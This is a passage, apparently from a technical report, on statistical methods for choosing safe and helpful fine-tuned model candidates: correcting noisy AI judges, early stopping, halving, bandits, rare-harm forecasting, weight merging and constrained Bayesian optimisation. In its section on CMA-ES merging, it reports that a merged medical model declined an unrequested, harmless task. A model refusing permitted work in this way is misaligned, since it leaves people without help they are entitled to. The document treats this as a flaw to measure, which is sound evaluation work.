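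The reference labels are questionable. Jeon and colleagues say the labels describe the prompts, not the responses, yet the figures imply that only about 5% of the examples were harmful, which is very low for collections made up mostly of harmful requests. The top judge also follows the protocol of AILuminate, the benchmark that supplied 1,200 of the 1,400 prompts. The table is therefore better evidence of how much judges differ than of which one is right.

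The training labels had a similar problem. Jeon and colleagues trained the encoders on the majority vote of seven judges over 563,216 responses. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several judges, is 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.232 on the full data and about 0.805 on only the responses that either no judge or at least five judges called harmful. Agreement was bound to rise because this filter removes the disputed cases. An encoder trained on these votes can't resolve whether a response is harmful when the judges disagree.

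The encoders were also given only the final question and answer of each conversation. On decomposition attacks, which spread a harmful purpose over several turns, Ettin-150M missed 50.6% of the harmful responses and Ettin-400M missed 11.6%.

Jeon and colleagues suggest using encoders as a first filter. If Ettin-400M screens all 736,000 responses and passes the 13.4% it flags to Claude Sonnet, judging costs about $310 instead of $1,987. But the filter misses 14.6% of the harmful responses, so Sonnet, the better judge, never checks them. If Sonnet raised no false alarms, a candidate with a true harm rate of 2.3% would appear to have a rate of at most 1.96% and would pass a 2% limit. A word list misses fewer harmful responses but saves little, because it would still send three-quarters of the responses to Sonnet.

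### Testing on a chosen subset of prompts

Some test items are more informative than others. For example, if every earlier model refused a prompt, the next one probably will too. Pilditch reviews methods that estimate each item's difficulty from earlier models' results and then give a new model only the most informative items. One of these methods cut the number of items by up to 90%. The methods usually need existing results from other models, which a developer with a new safety test may not have.

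The savings depend on the new model failing in the same ways as earlier models. Fine-tuning can cause new kinds of failure. In one case, models trained on multiple-choice questions began answering everything with a single letter. A damaged candidate may also answer a prompt that every earlier model refused.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use an estimate that remains correct on average even when the predictions are wrong. Let pᵢ be the predicted probability of a harmful response to prompt i, and qᵢ the probability of choosing that prompt for the next test. Each test produces the estimate

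average of all pᵢ + (result − pᵢ) / (N × qᵢ)

where the result is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. The developer averages these estimates over her tests. The second term corrects the prediction, and dividing by qᵢ gives more weight to prompts that she rarely chooses.

That weight can make the estimate unstable. Suppose a developer runs 500 tests on prompts drawn from a set of 1,000. If a prompt she thought was safe had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being chosen on each draw, and it produces a harmful response, that one result adds two percentage points to her estimated harm rate. It would add 0.2 points if every prompt were equally likely to be chosen. Hsu and Shekhar found that choosing prompts uniformly at random sometimes beat the more elaborate rules, so a developer can reasonably start with a random subset that covers every kind of harm.

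### Correcting many cheap labels with a few trusted ones

A developer can also keep a cheap judge and estimate how wrong it is. The simplest way is to measure the judge's error rates on a set of human-labelled responses and solve the earlier formula for the true rate:

h = (measured rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

As before, f is the judge's false-alarm rate and m is its miss rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects scores in this way. When the judge is poor, the denominator is small and magnifies every error in the other numbers.

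Prediction-powered inference avoids the division. The judge labels a large set of responses, and a person labels a small random set that the judge labels too. The estimate is

judge's rate on the large set − (judge's rate on the small set − person's rate on the small set)

Suppose the judge flags 288 of 10,000 responses, or 2.88%. On another 500 responses, the judge flags 14 (2.8%) and the person finds five harmful (1.0%). The judge's rate on those 500 is 1.8 percentage points higher than the person's, so the corrected estimate is 2.88% − 1.8% = 1.08%.

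Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give exact variance formulas for this method and for a tuned version. The tuned estimate is

person's rate on the small set + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the small set)

Setting λ to 1 gives the ordinary method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The table applies their formulas to a judge that misses 10% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, with 10,000 judge labels and 500 human labels. It gives standard errors in percentage points, using the best λ for each row.

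| True harm rate | Human labels alone | Ordinary method | Tuned method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| 2% | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| 5% | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 1.79 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

At a harm rate of 20%, the tuned method is as precise as about 2,000 human labels. At 1%, its precision matches about 680, and the ordinary method does worse than ignoring the judge. The judge's false alarms outnumber the harmful responses by about two to one at that rate, so correcting for them adds more noise than the extra labels remove. Many developers will set limits in this range, where the method helps least.

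Even the tuned figure for 1% is optimistic, because the developer must estimate λ from about five harmful responses. Chen and colleagues' simulations started at a rate of 10%, and they also tested the methods on people's preferences between pairs of chatbots, using human labels for a tenth of the comparisons. The tuned method's 90% intervals contained the true win rate about 90% of the time. In some cases, intervals based on the judge alone never contained the true win rate.

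At low rates, it is better to select more carefully which responses a person reads. With the same judge and a true rate of 1%, the developer could have her reviewer read all of the about 288 flagged responses among the 10,000 and use the remaining 212 readings for a random sample of the rest. If she weights each label by the number of responses it represents, the standard error falls to about 0.23 points. But four times in five, the sample of 212 unflagged responses will contain no harmful ones, so her estimate will leave out everything the judge missed.

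Human labels for one candidate may not work for another, because AI judges make different mistakes on different models. In Chen and colleagues' preference data, GPT-4o-mini recognised an estimated 74% of Claude Opus 4's losses to one rival and 44% of its losses to another, although each estimate rests on fewer than 50 human labels. At a minute per response, labelling 500 responses for each of 64 candidates would take a reviewer more than 500 hours, so a developer should save this labelling for the few candidates left at the end.

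In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to a limit, converting the limit on true harm into a limit on the judge's flags. With the example judge, a 2% limit becomes 3.76%, which they then lower to allow for uncertainty about the judge. They found that this beats human labels alone only when the judge is good enough, and that versions of prediction-powered inference were generally better at recognising safe models. The advantage of their method is that it shows the developer what kind of mistakes the judge makes.

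### Stopping a test early

If a candidate gives ten harmful responses to the first 20 prompts, the developer doesn't need to run the other 480. Stopping early because the result looks good is riskier. Suppose she checks after every response, starting at the 30th, and accepts a candidate as soon as its measured harm rate is below 2%. A candidate with a true harm rate of 3% has a 40% chance of passing at the first check, and if it fails, it can still pass at a later one.

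As Hsu and Shekhar explain, an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a number of responses fixed in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of wider intervals that, with a stated probability, all contain the true rate, so the developer can check the results as often as she likes. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one to stop testing as soon as the whole interval is above or below the limit. The paper deals with false statements, but the same rule works for harmful ones.

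Hsu and Shekhar build their sequences from running scores that measure the evidence against each possible rate. A simple version of such a score can eliminate bad candidates:

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. Multiply it by 4 after each harmful response and by 0.939 after each harmless one.
3. Drop the candidate if the score reaches 20.

Each multiplier is the probability of a result at a harm rate of 8% divided by its probability at the limit of 2% (0.08/0.02 for a harmful response, 0.92/0.98 for a harmless one). For a candidate within the limit, the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however long the test runs. Three harmful responses among the first 21 are enough to drop a candidate. A candidate with a harm rate of 10% lasts an average of between 37 and 54 responses. One with a rate of 4% may never be dropped, because the multipliers are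 set for a rate of 8%.

Pilditch's tool optstop, developed at the UK AI Security Institute, instead stops when an estimate is precise enough. By default, it waits until a 97% credible interval is less than five percentage points wide. Such an interval contains the true value with 97% probability under the statistical model. In nine trials of 1,980 or 2,000 responses each, optstop would have cut the number of responses by 57% to 97%, and the average score changed by only 0.6 points on a scale of 100.

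A developer testing for harm should expect to save less. The nine trials covered mathematics, science, general knowledge and writing, and none tested safety. They also sent every item ten times, which left a lot of repetition to cut. A five-point interval is also too wide for checking a 2% limit, since it could run from 0% to nearly 5%. When the measured rate falls below 1%, the tool treats the interval as five times wider than it is, but it doesn't do this for a candidate at 1.5% unless the developer changes the settings.

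### Successive halving

Early stopping evaluates each candidate separately, while successive halving compares all the candidates and tests the better ones on more prompts. Suppose a developer has 64 candidates and would otherwise test each on 400 prompts.

| Round | Candidates | Prompts per candidate so far | New responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 50 | 3,200 |
| 2 | 32 | 100 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 16 | 200 | 1,600 |
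| 4 | 8 | 400 | 1,600 |

The total is 8,000 responses instead of 25,600. The main danger is in the first round, when each candidate has answered only 50 prompts. Suppose three harmful responses eliminate a candidate.

| True harm rate | Dropped in round 1 | Survives round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 99% |
| 2% | 8% | 92% |
| 5% | 46% | 54% |
| 10% | 89% | 11% |

The rule removes most of the very bad candidates and few good ones, but a candidate at 5% has a roughly even chance of being removed. Later rounds will catch many of those that pass. A good candidate that is removed is lost permanently, though this may not matter much if others are nearly as useful.

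If the developer keeps the half of the candidates with the lowest harm rates, she will tend to favour those that refuse too much, and with only 50 prompts many will be tied at zero or one harmful response. If she ranks by helpfulness alone, she may keep the most dangerous ones. It makes more sense to drop candidates that clearly break a limit and rank the rest by helpfulness. She would then also need over-refusal and helpfulness tests in each round, which the 8,000 responses don't include.

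All the candidates should answer the same prompts, drawn at random from every category. The survivors' early scores will also be too good, because luck helped them survive. Candidates with a true harm rate of 10% that get through round 1 will have averaged only 3.3% on its 50 prompts.

Abandoning settings that look poor after a short run can save on training in the same way. This is less reliable for safety, because Springer and colleagues' analysis suggests that the damage may appear only late in training.

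### Finding the best feasible candidate with a bandit method

Halving fixes the number of prompts in each round, whereas a bandit method selects the next candidate to test after each result or small batch. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts.

The method keeps a confidence interval for each measure to find the best feasible candidate. In this invented example, the harm limit is 2% and every candidate already meets the over-refusal limit.

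| Candidate | Helpfulness | Harm rate | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70–74 | 0.4–1.6% | feasible |
| B | 75–79 | 1.1–3.5% | may be feasible |
| C | 62–66 | 0.5–3.0% | less helpful than A |
| D | 80–84 | 2.6–6.0% | infeasible |

Only B needs more testing, and only on harmful prompts. The developer doesn't need to know whether C is feasible, because A is feasible and more helpful. She also doesn't need to know D's exact helpfulness. She chooses B if its harm interval falls below 2% and A if it rises above 2%.

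A candidate very close to the limit can use up the whole budget. If B's true harm rate is 1.9%, the developer needs about 75,000 prompts to bring two standard errors down to the 0.1-percentage-point gap between that rate and the limit. She therefore needs to set a maximum number of prompts and treat any candidate still undecided at that point as infeasible.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) compared bandit rules for finding the top candidates with a language model as judge, but without safety or helpfulness limits. The rules included Thompson sampling, which picks the next candidate according to its estimated chance of being the best, and LUCB, which tests the candidates on the boundary between those it would keep and those it would drop. The study's own rule beat testing the candidates in rotation. But when the judge's verdicts varied from one call to the next, as they do in practice,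 that rule no longer did clearly better than Thompson sampling or LUCB, so a developer can start with a standard rule.

A bandit rule cannot correct a judge's bias, and combining a bandit with prediction-powered inference requires care. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most versions of prediction-powered inference assume a fixed sampling plan, while a bandit uses earlier results to choose what to test. The same objection applies to halving.

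### Harms too rare for the test

All these methods need fewer responses because they concentrate on differences that a small test can detect. Some harms are too rare for a small test to detect. If one request in 10,000 produces a harmful response, a 500-prompt test has a 95% chance of producing none. A service that receives a million such requests would still give about 100 harmful responses.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, look for warning signs in prompts that the model has so far refused. A prompt that the model refuses every time in a small test may still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting it to comply. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. The highest elicitation probability tends to rise as a developer samples more prompts, and Jones and colleagues found that the increase follows a regular pattern.

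Their method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each one is, such as one prompt in 100 or one in 1,000, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in real use, and convert the score back to a probability.

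The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maximums and minimums. It means that the logarithm of p shrinks towards zero by the same proportion (a quarter in this invented example) each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

| Number of prompts | Largest elicitation probability | As a power of ten | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 10^−4 | measured |
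| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10^−3 | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | 10^−2.25 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | 10^−1.69 | forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They forecast the largest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts from samples of 100 to 1,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

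Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which the developer can compute in a single pass through the model. But a model can give the same dangerous information in many different words. To account for this, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts, at least a million in total, and used a keyword to identify useful instructions. In this smaller experiment, the forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the largest probability would exceed 50%.

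A developer who sampled 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts would need 100,000 responses per candidate, far more than the 8,000 that halving used for all 64. This makes sense only for two or three finalists, perhaps to separate candidates that gave no harmful responses in the ordinary test. She can generate somewhat fewer responses by dropping prompts that are clearly not among the riskiest, as Jones and colleagues suggest, since the forecast uses only the top ten.

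The forecasts assume that real users will send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test. Someone trying to misuse the model will change tactics after each refusal, and Jones and colleagues did not test for that. They also extrapolated by at most a factor of a thousand, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would require a factor of a million.

A developer can also train a model to produce examples of the rare behaviour, to see what it looks like. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for doing this efficiently with behaviours such as profanity and switching language. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline, which samples the original model until the behaviour appears and then fine-tunes the model on the responses that show it. If a behaviour appears once in 10,000 responses, the baseline needs about a million responses to collect 100 examples.

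## How are candidates searched by grids, evolution and merging?

Cheaper tests only help a developer choose among the candidates she already has, so she also has to decide which learning rates, data mixes and merges to try.

### Grids and random draws

In a grid search, the developer lists a few values for each hyperparameter and trains a model at every combination. For example, six learning rates, six batch sizes and three choices for the number of passes through the data require 108 training runs, and adding four adapter ranks would raise that to 432.

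A random search draws every value at random from a range and stops when the budget runs out. A grid of 108 runs with six learning rates tests only those six, while 108 random draws can test up to 108. Testing more values helps when one hyperparameter matters much more than the rest, as the learning rate often does. If one setting in 20 is good enough, 59 random draws have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, however many hyperparameters there are.

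Grid search has an advantage over random search where a small change in a setting can sharply reduce safety. Each setting on the grid has neighbours one step away, so the developer can see whether a small change in the learning rate would push a candidate over a limit. Random draws are unevenly spaced, so she may have to train those neighbours separately.

### A sweep of 108 settings

Li and colleagues ran a full grid of training settings before they chose among their fifteen data mixes. They took the same Llama model, which had no safety training, and fine-tuned it on 1,200 harmful requests with safe responses. The learning rate ranged from 0.000001 to 0.00005, the number of passes through the data from one to three, and the batch size from 1 to 32 examples on each of eight processors. They measured the unsafe rate of all 108 models on two benchmarks.

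Li and colleagues measured over-refusal for only 60 of the models, leaving out the two highest learning rates and one of the batch sizes. Skipping a model makes sense if it has already broken the harm limit, but they set no limit and don't explain the omission. Without these measurements, we can't tell whether any of the other 48 models would have been feasible.

The over-refusal test used 250 harmless prompts and counted a response as a refusal if it began with a listed phrase. Li and colleagues chose this method for speed and cost, but having Claude Haiku judge all 27,000 responses from the 108 models would have cost about $24 at the price used earlier. The phrase list suited the training data, which they picked because its responses often open with "I'm sorry" or something similar. The list suits their final dataset less well, because that dataset teaches a model to answer the harmless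 part of a request and decline the rest.

The winning setting had a learning rate of 0.000001, two passes over the data and one example per processor. The learning rate and batch size were the smallest in the grid, so a better setting may lie outside it, and the usual next step is to extend the grid in that direction. Li and colleagues used the winning setting to choose their data mix, but they trained with a learning rate ten times higher for their main comparison of datasets. A different mix might have come out best at that higher rate.

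### What an F1 score leaves unconstrained

Li and colleagues picked the winner by its F1 score, which combines two rates into one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here R is 1 minus the average unsafe rate, and P is 1 minus the average over-refusal rate. The score is high only when both rates are fairly low, but it sets no maximum for either. The table shows three versions of the same Llama model, each trained on 2,400 examples.

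| Training examples | Unsafe rate | Over-refusal rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and over-refusal | 4.4% | 27.7% | 82.3 |
| Over-refusal only | 27.4% | 18.1% | 77.0 |
| Safety only | 2.1% | 56.5% | 60.3 |

Only the model with the lowest F1 would meet a 3% harm limit. The model ranked above it gives unsafe responses 13 times as often.

F1 also sets a tradeoff between over-refusal and harm that nobody chose. For small changes, F1 stays the same if over-refusal falls by one percentage point and harm rises by (R/P)² points. That rise is about five points for the model trained only on safety examples, and roughly one point when both rates are near zero.

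Averages can also hide a bad result. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on several datasets, the version with the highest F1 had an average unsafe rate of 9.7%, but 26.2% on one set of jailbreak prompts.

The F1 score doesn't measure helpfulness. A model that replies to everything with harmless gibberish could get a perfect F1, because the phrase list would find no refusals and a classifier may well label the responses safe. A high learning rate can produce such a model, which is a good reason to test accuracy during the sweep.

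### Making candidates without training

Every point on a grid needs its own training run. Merging makes new candidates from models the developer already has, with no further training. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain why this often works. Fine-tuning moves the weights a fairly short way, so models that started from the same checkpoint tend to stay in one low-loss region, and a weighted average of them tends to stay there too. Averaging models trained from scratch usually works badly, because each stores its features in a different order.

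A simple bound shows why distance matters. For an equal average of two models,

loss of the average − average of the two losses ≤ (L/8) × d²

where d is the distance between the two sets of weights and L is the most that the slope of the loss can change per unit of distance. Halving the distance cuts the worst case to a quarter.

The bound covers only the loss, which is a poor predictor of refusals. In the Gemma merges, a small change in the merging weight sharply lowered the safety score but hardly affected instruction following. A developer can make merges much faster than she can test them, so testing takes up nearly all of the search time.

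### SafeMERGE, step by step

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, use merging to repair a model that has lost some of its safety in fine-tuning. Their method changes only certain layers:

1. Fine-tune a chat model on the task with LoRA. Call the update to one layer's weights ΔW.
2. Fine-tune the original chat model separately on harmful requests with safe answers. Call this update ΔS. The same safe model can serve for many tasks.
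3. For each layer, subtract the weights of the version from before chat training from those of the chat model. Call the difference V. It stands for the direction in which alignment moved the layer.
4. Calculate C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the overall size of V, and then ρ, the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW. A low ρ means that the task moved the layer away from the alignment direction.
5. If ρ is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with αΔW + (1 − α)ΔS. Otherwise, leave the layer alone.

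The developer searches over τ and α. Raising τ changes more layers, and lowering α puts more of the safe model into each changed layer. For the Llama models, Djuhera and colleagues settled on an α of 0.8 and a τ of 0.7 or 0.75, which changed 28 or 29 of the 64 adapted layers. With α fixed, the merge changes only when τ passes some layer's ρ, so 64 layers give at most 65 different merges, and a very fine grid for τ is pointless.

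V is an imperfect guide to safety because chat training also teaches a model to follow instructions. The formula for ρ also ignores sign, so the method would treat an update that exactly reversed a layer's alignment the same as one that doubled it.

It still worked well in the tests. The table covers models fine-tuned on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The harm rates come from the DirectHarm benchmark, with Llama Guard 3 as judge. Each cell lists the values for the original model, the fine-tuned model and the merge, in that order.

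| Model | Mathematics accuracy | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.7% / 27.4% / 27.0% | 5.0% / 27.8% / 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8% / 78.2% / 78.5% | 11.3% / 28.3% / 8.8% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 58.4% / 70.1% / 72.9% | 18.2% / 25.3% / 8.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.6% / 77.0% / 78.4% | 14.2% / 22.1% / 10.1% |

The merges kept almost all of the accuracy gained in fine-tuning or added to it. If the limit on harm were "no worse than the starting model", three merges would pass and the Llama 2 merge would fail. None would meet a 2% limit.

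Mixing 2,500 safety examples into the task data was the strongest alternative. It gave Llama 3.1 a harm rate of 12.5% and an accuracy of 77.4%, but the merge did better on both. The merge's results depended heavily on how layers were chosen. When Djuhera and colleagues chose them by how far they had moved instead of in which direction, accuracy fell to 42.1% and the harm rate rose to 17.4%.

They did not measure over-refusal. They trained safe models on 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 examples and kept the one with the lowest harm rate. This rule can easily favour a model that refuses too much, and some of that tendency could pass into the merged model.

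Djuhera and colleagues also tuned τ and α on the test prompts, which can inflate the chosen merge's scores. To check, they tuned Llama 3.1 on 20% of the data for the mathematics task and tested it on the remaining 80%. The best τ was about 0.7, close to the 0.75 they had found for this model with all the data. They describe the scores on the 80% as statistically consistent with the main results but don't report them. The check is reassuring about τ for this model and task, but it doesn't cover the other merges.

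### Evolving a merge with CMA-ES

A grid search is practical when a merge has only two coefficients. If each layer gets its own two, a 28-layer model has 56 coefficients, and a grid with three values for each would need about 5 × 10²⁶ merges. Zhao, Mou and colleagues (2026) searched a space of this kind in *The Forgotten Shield* using the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES).

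Their starting point was Lingshu-7B, a medical model that reads text and images. Its makers had fine-tuned it from a general model, and it had become less safe in the process. Zhao and colleagues built two directions in weight space. The medical direction runs from the general model to Lingshu. The safety direction runs to the general model from a copy that they had deliberately made unsafe. They removed the part of the safety direction that lay along the medical one, so that adding safety would not also move the model along the medical direction. Each layer l of the merge is then

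original weights + a(l) × safety direction + b(l) × medical direction

and the search looks for good values of a and b.

CMA-ES draws sets of coefficients from a bell-shaped distribution, scores the resulting merges, and shifts the distribution towards the better ones. In an invented example with two coefficients, the distribution starts centred at 0.7 for safety and 0.9 for medicine.

| Merge | Safety coefficient | Medical coefficient | Score |
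|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 61 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 66 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 78 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 64 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 81 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 75 |

Merges 3, 5 and 6 score best. Their coefficients average 0.9 for safety and 1.1 for medicine, and these averages become the new centre of the distribution. Among these three merges, a higher safety coefficient goes with a higher medical one, so the method also stretches the distribution diagonally, and the next draws tend to raise or lower both coefficients together. The covariance matrix records this shape. Real versions give the best merges extra weight and change the shape gradually over many rounds.

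The method needs only scores, so it works with a harm rate, which has no usable slope. But it needs many scores. Sixteen merges a round for 100 rounds makes 1,600 merges, and testing each on 1,000 short prompts would cost about $1,900, at the same rates that give $77 for 64 candidates. Bayesian optimisation can also search merges and is usually meant to need far fewer tests. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many merges they scored, and they say the cost for larger models is an open question.

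The table averages their results over 15 safety tests and eight medical tests.

| Version of Lingshu | Average harm rate | Average medical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.9% | 61.6% |
| Merge with two coefficients for the whole model | 9.6% | 60.6% |
| Merge with two coefficients per layer | 2.0% | 59.2% |
| Three random merges (average) | 13.7% | 51.0% |

The paper's main results for Lingshu come from a merge with two coefficients for the whole model, although its method section describes separate coefficients for each layer. The per-layer merge was safer but less accurate on six of the eight medical tests. A per-layer search can copy any whole-model merge by giving every layer the same coefficients, so the lower accuracy probably came from what the score rewarded or from stopping the search too soon.

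The random merges are a weak comparison. Zhao and colleagues averaged the results of three merges from the first round, and the medical scores varied widely. A real random search would score as many merges as CMA-ES did and keep the best one. It might still lose to CMA-ES, but this experiment doesn't test that.

Over-refusal is not measured here either, and one published response is somewhat concerning. The merged model was right to refuse when asked to invent a medical history to justify unnecessary knee surgery, but it declined to write "medical exemption letters for physical education", which nobody had requested.

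### Penalty weights and hard limits

Zhao and colleagues describe their aim as the best medical performance that satisfies safety constraints. The score they maximise, however, is a weighted sum:

score = λ₁ × medical accuracy + λ₂ × safety

The weighted sum contains no limit, and the paper doesn't report its two weights. With equal weights, the per-layer merge has the highest score in the table, but a developer with a 10% harm limit would choose the whole-model merge, which meets the limit and is more accurate. For the weighted sum to select that merge, she would have to give accuracy between 5.4 and 39 times the weight of safety, and she could work out that range only after seeing the results.

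A penalty function comes closer to a limit, because it subtracts nothing until a candidate crosses one:

score = h(c) − λ × max(0, harm(c) − α) − μ × max(0, over(c) − β)

Among the invented candidates A to D from the first example, with the same limits and μ still set to 1, B has a helpfulness of 78 and exceeds the harm limit by two points. With λ at 2, B scores 74 and beats A, the best feasible candidate, which scores 71. With any λ above 3.5, A wins. A penalty function selects the best feasible candidate at any large enough weight, whereas the ordinary weighted sum chose A only within a narrow range of weights, because a higher weight favoured D, which is safer than it needs to be.

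She can also use comparison rules instead of weights, because CMA-ES uses the scores only to rank the merges in each round. A feasible merge ranks above an infeasible one. Feasible merges rank by helpfulness, and infeasible ones by how far they exceed the limits, with each excess divided by its limit so that the two kinds can be added. In early rounds, when every merge may be infeasible, these rules still give the search a direction, which it would lack if she simply discarded infeasible merges.

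Neither approach removes the noise in the measured rates. A merge with a true harm rate of 2.3% will sometimes have a measured rate of 1.8%, and a search that scores hundreds of merges on the same prompts will tend to select those that scored well by chance.

### Searching guardrails around a frozen model

A developer who can't change a model's weights can still search over the safeguards around the model. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025), a small single-author study, did this for Mistral-7B-Instruct. It used a full grid search to test all 48 combinations of four optional safety instructions and three filter modes, each on 50 malware requests, 50 jailbreaks and 50 harmless prompts.

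Abdulkadir then searched the same settings with Optuna, an open-source program for tuning hyperparameters. The search ran 24 trials with ten prompts from each dataset, and Abdulkadir retested the top five settings on the full 150 prompts. Abdulkadir reports similar results from roughly a tenth of the evaluations and an eighth of the time. But the Optuna search used 1,470 prompts (720 in the trials and 750 in the retests), which is about a fifth of the 7,200 used by the grid.

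Most of the reduction in prompts came from the shorter first test, since running all 48 settings on ten prompts per dataset and retesting the top five would have taken 2,190 prompts. Random search would also have been hard to beat in such a small search space, because 24 settings drawn at random from the 48 have a 97.5% chance of including at least one of the best five. The study doesn't compare Optuna with random search.

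Its safety figures are hard to interpret because the same classifier both filtered the responses and judged them. The "mild" filter replaced a response with a refusal when the classifier put the chance of harm at 0.5 or more. The "strict" filter required 0.8 or more, so as printed it is the looser of the two. The results fit those thresholds, since jailbreaks succeeded at least as often under the strict filter as under the mild one. But the classifier still counted about 90% of jailbreaks as successful after mild filtering, so either it used a lower threshold when judging or it marked the refusals themselves as harmful.

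Abdulkadir ranked the settings by a weighted sum, with weights of 0.4 each for malware and jailbreak success and 0.1 each for delay and for harmful responses to harmless prompts. The last measure would miss over-refusal, since a refusal isn't a harmful response. One setting ranked first even though jailbreaks succeeded at least 88% of the time in every setting listed, so none would have met any reasonable harm limit.

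## How does constrained Bayesian optimisation work, and does it suit safety scores?

A search that scores 1,600 merges is affordable when each merge takes minutes to build and test, but few developers can pay for 1,600 training runs. Bayesian optimisation is meant for budgets of tens or a few hundred candidates. It uses the results so far to predict how untested candidates would score, and the predictions determine which candidate to test next. The method repeats a loop:

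1. Test a few candidates spread across the range of settings.
2. Fit a surrogate to each score: one for helpfulness, one for the harm rate and one for over-refusal.
3. Rate the untested settings with an acquisition function, a formula for how much a test of each would be worth. Train or merge the candidate with the highest rating, and test it.
4. Add its scores to the data and go back to step 2, until the budget runs out.

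Rating a setting takes only arithmetic on the surrogates' predictions, so a computer can rate thousands of settings between training runs.

### Predictions from a Gaussian process

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. It assumes that the scores of any group of settings follow a joint normal distribution, in which nearby settings have strongly correlated scores and distant ones have almost independent scores. For each untested setting it gives a predicted mean and a standard deviation, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. With only one tested candidate, the formulas are short:

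predicted mean = m + ρ(y − m)
standard deviation = s√(1 − ρ²)

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation that the developer expects before any test, y is the tested candidate's score, and ρ is the correlation between the tested and untested candidates' scores. Suppose she expects a helpfulness of 0.65 ± 0.05 and the first candidate scores 0.71. The table uses an assumed correlation of 0.8 between scores at learning rates that differ by a factor of two, with the correlation falling along a bell curve as the gap widens.

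| Learning rate | Correlation | Predicted helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the tested candidate's | 1.00 | 0.710 ± 0.000 |
| Twice as high | 0.80 | 0.698 ± 0.030 |
| Four times as high | 0.41 | 0.675 ± 0.046 |
| Eight times as high | 0.13 | 0.658 ± 0.050 |

Near the tested candidate, the prediction stays close to that candidate's score. Further away, it returns to what the developer expected at the start, with almost the original uncertainty. With more tested candidates, matrix algebra combines their scores. The software uses the scores to estimate how quickly the correlations decline along each hyperparameter, so the developer doesn't have to guess them.

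### One step of the search

The most common acquisition function is expected improvement. It is the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best feasible one so far, counting any shortfall as zero:

z = (μ − best) / σ
EI = σ(zΦ(z) + φ(z))

Here μ and σ are the predicted mean and standard deviation of the candidate's helpfulness, Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, and φ(z) is the height of its curve at z. Expected improvement is high when a candidate's prediction is good, and can also be high when the prediction is mediocre but very uncertain.

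A harm limit α adds a second quantity, the probability of feasibility:

PF = Φ((α − predicted harm rate) / its standard deviation)

Gardner, Kusner and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian Optimization with Inequality Constraints*, and Gelbart, Snoek and Adams (2014), in *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints*, multiply a candidate's expected improvement by the probability that it is feasible, because an infeasible candidate brings no improvement however helpful it is.

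Suppose the best feasible candidate so far has a helpfulness of 0.70 and the harm limit is 0.05.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted helpfulness | 0.72 ± 0.03 | 0.76 ± 0.03 |
| Predicted harm rate | 0.04 ± 0.02 | 0.08 ± 0.02 |
| z | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| Expected improvement | 0.025 | 0.060 |
| Probability of feasibility | 69% | 7% |
| Product | 0.017 | 0.004 |

B's expected improvement is more than twice A's, but B will probably break the limit, so the developer tests A next. If the prediction of B's harm rate were less certain, at 0.08 ± 0.05, B's probability of feasibility would rise to 27% and its product would be almost the same as A's. If the developer also limits over-refusal, the product includes one more probability.

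Multiplying the expected improvement by the probability of meeting the safety limit is correct only if the errors in the helpfulness and harm predictions are independent, which is doubtful for fine-tuned models. A candidate that refuses less than predicted may well score higher than predicted on both helpfulness and harm. The largest improvements then tend to come from candidates that break the limit, so the product overstates the expected benefit of testing a candidate.

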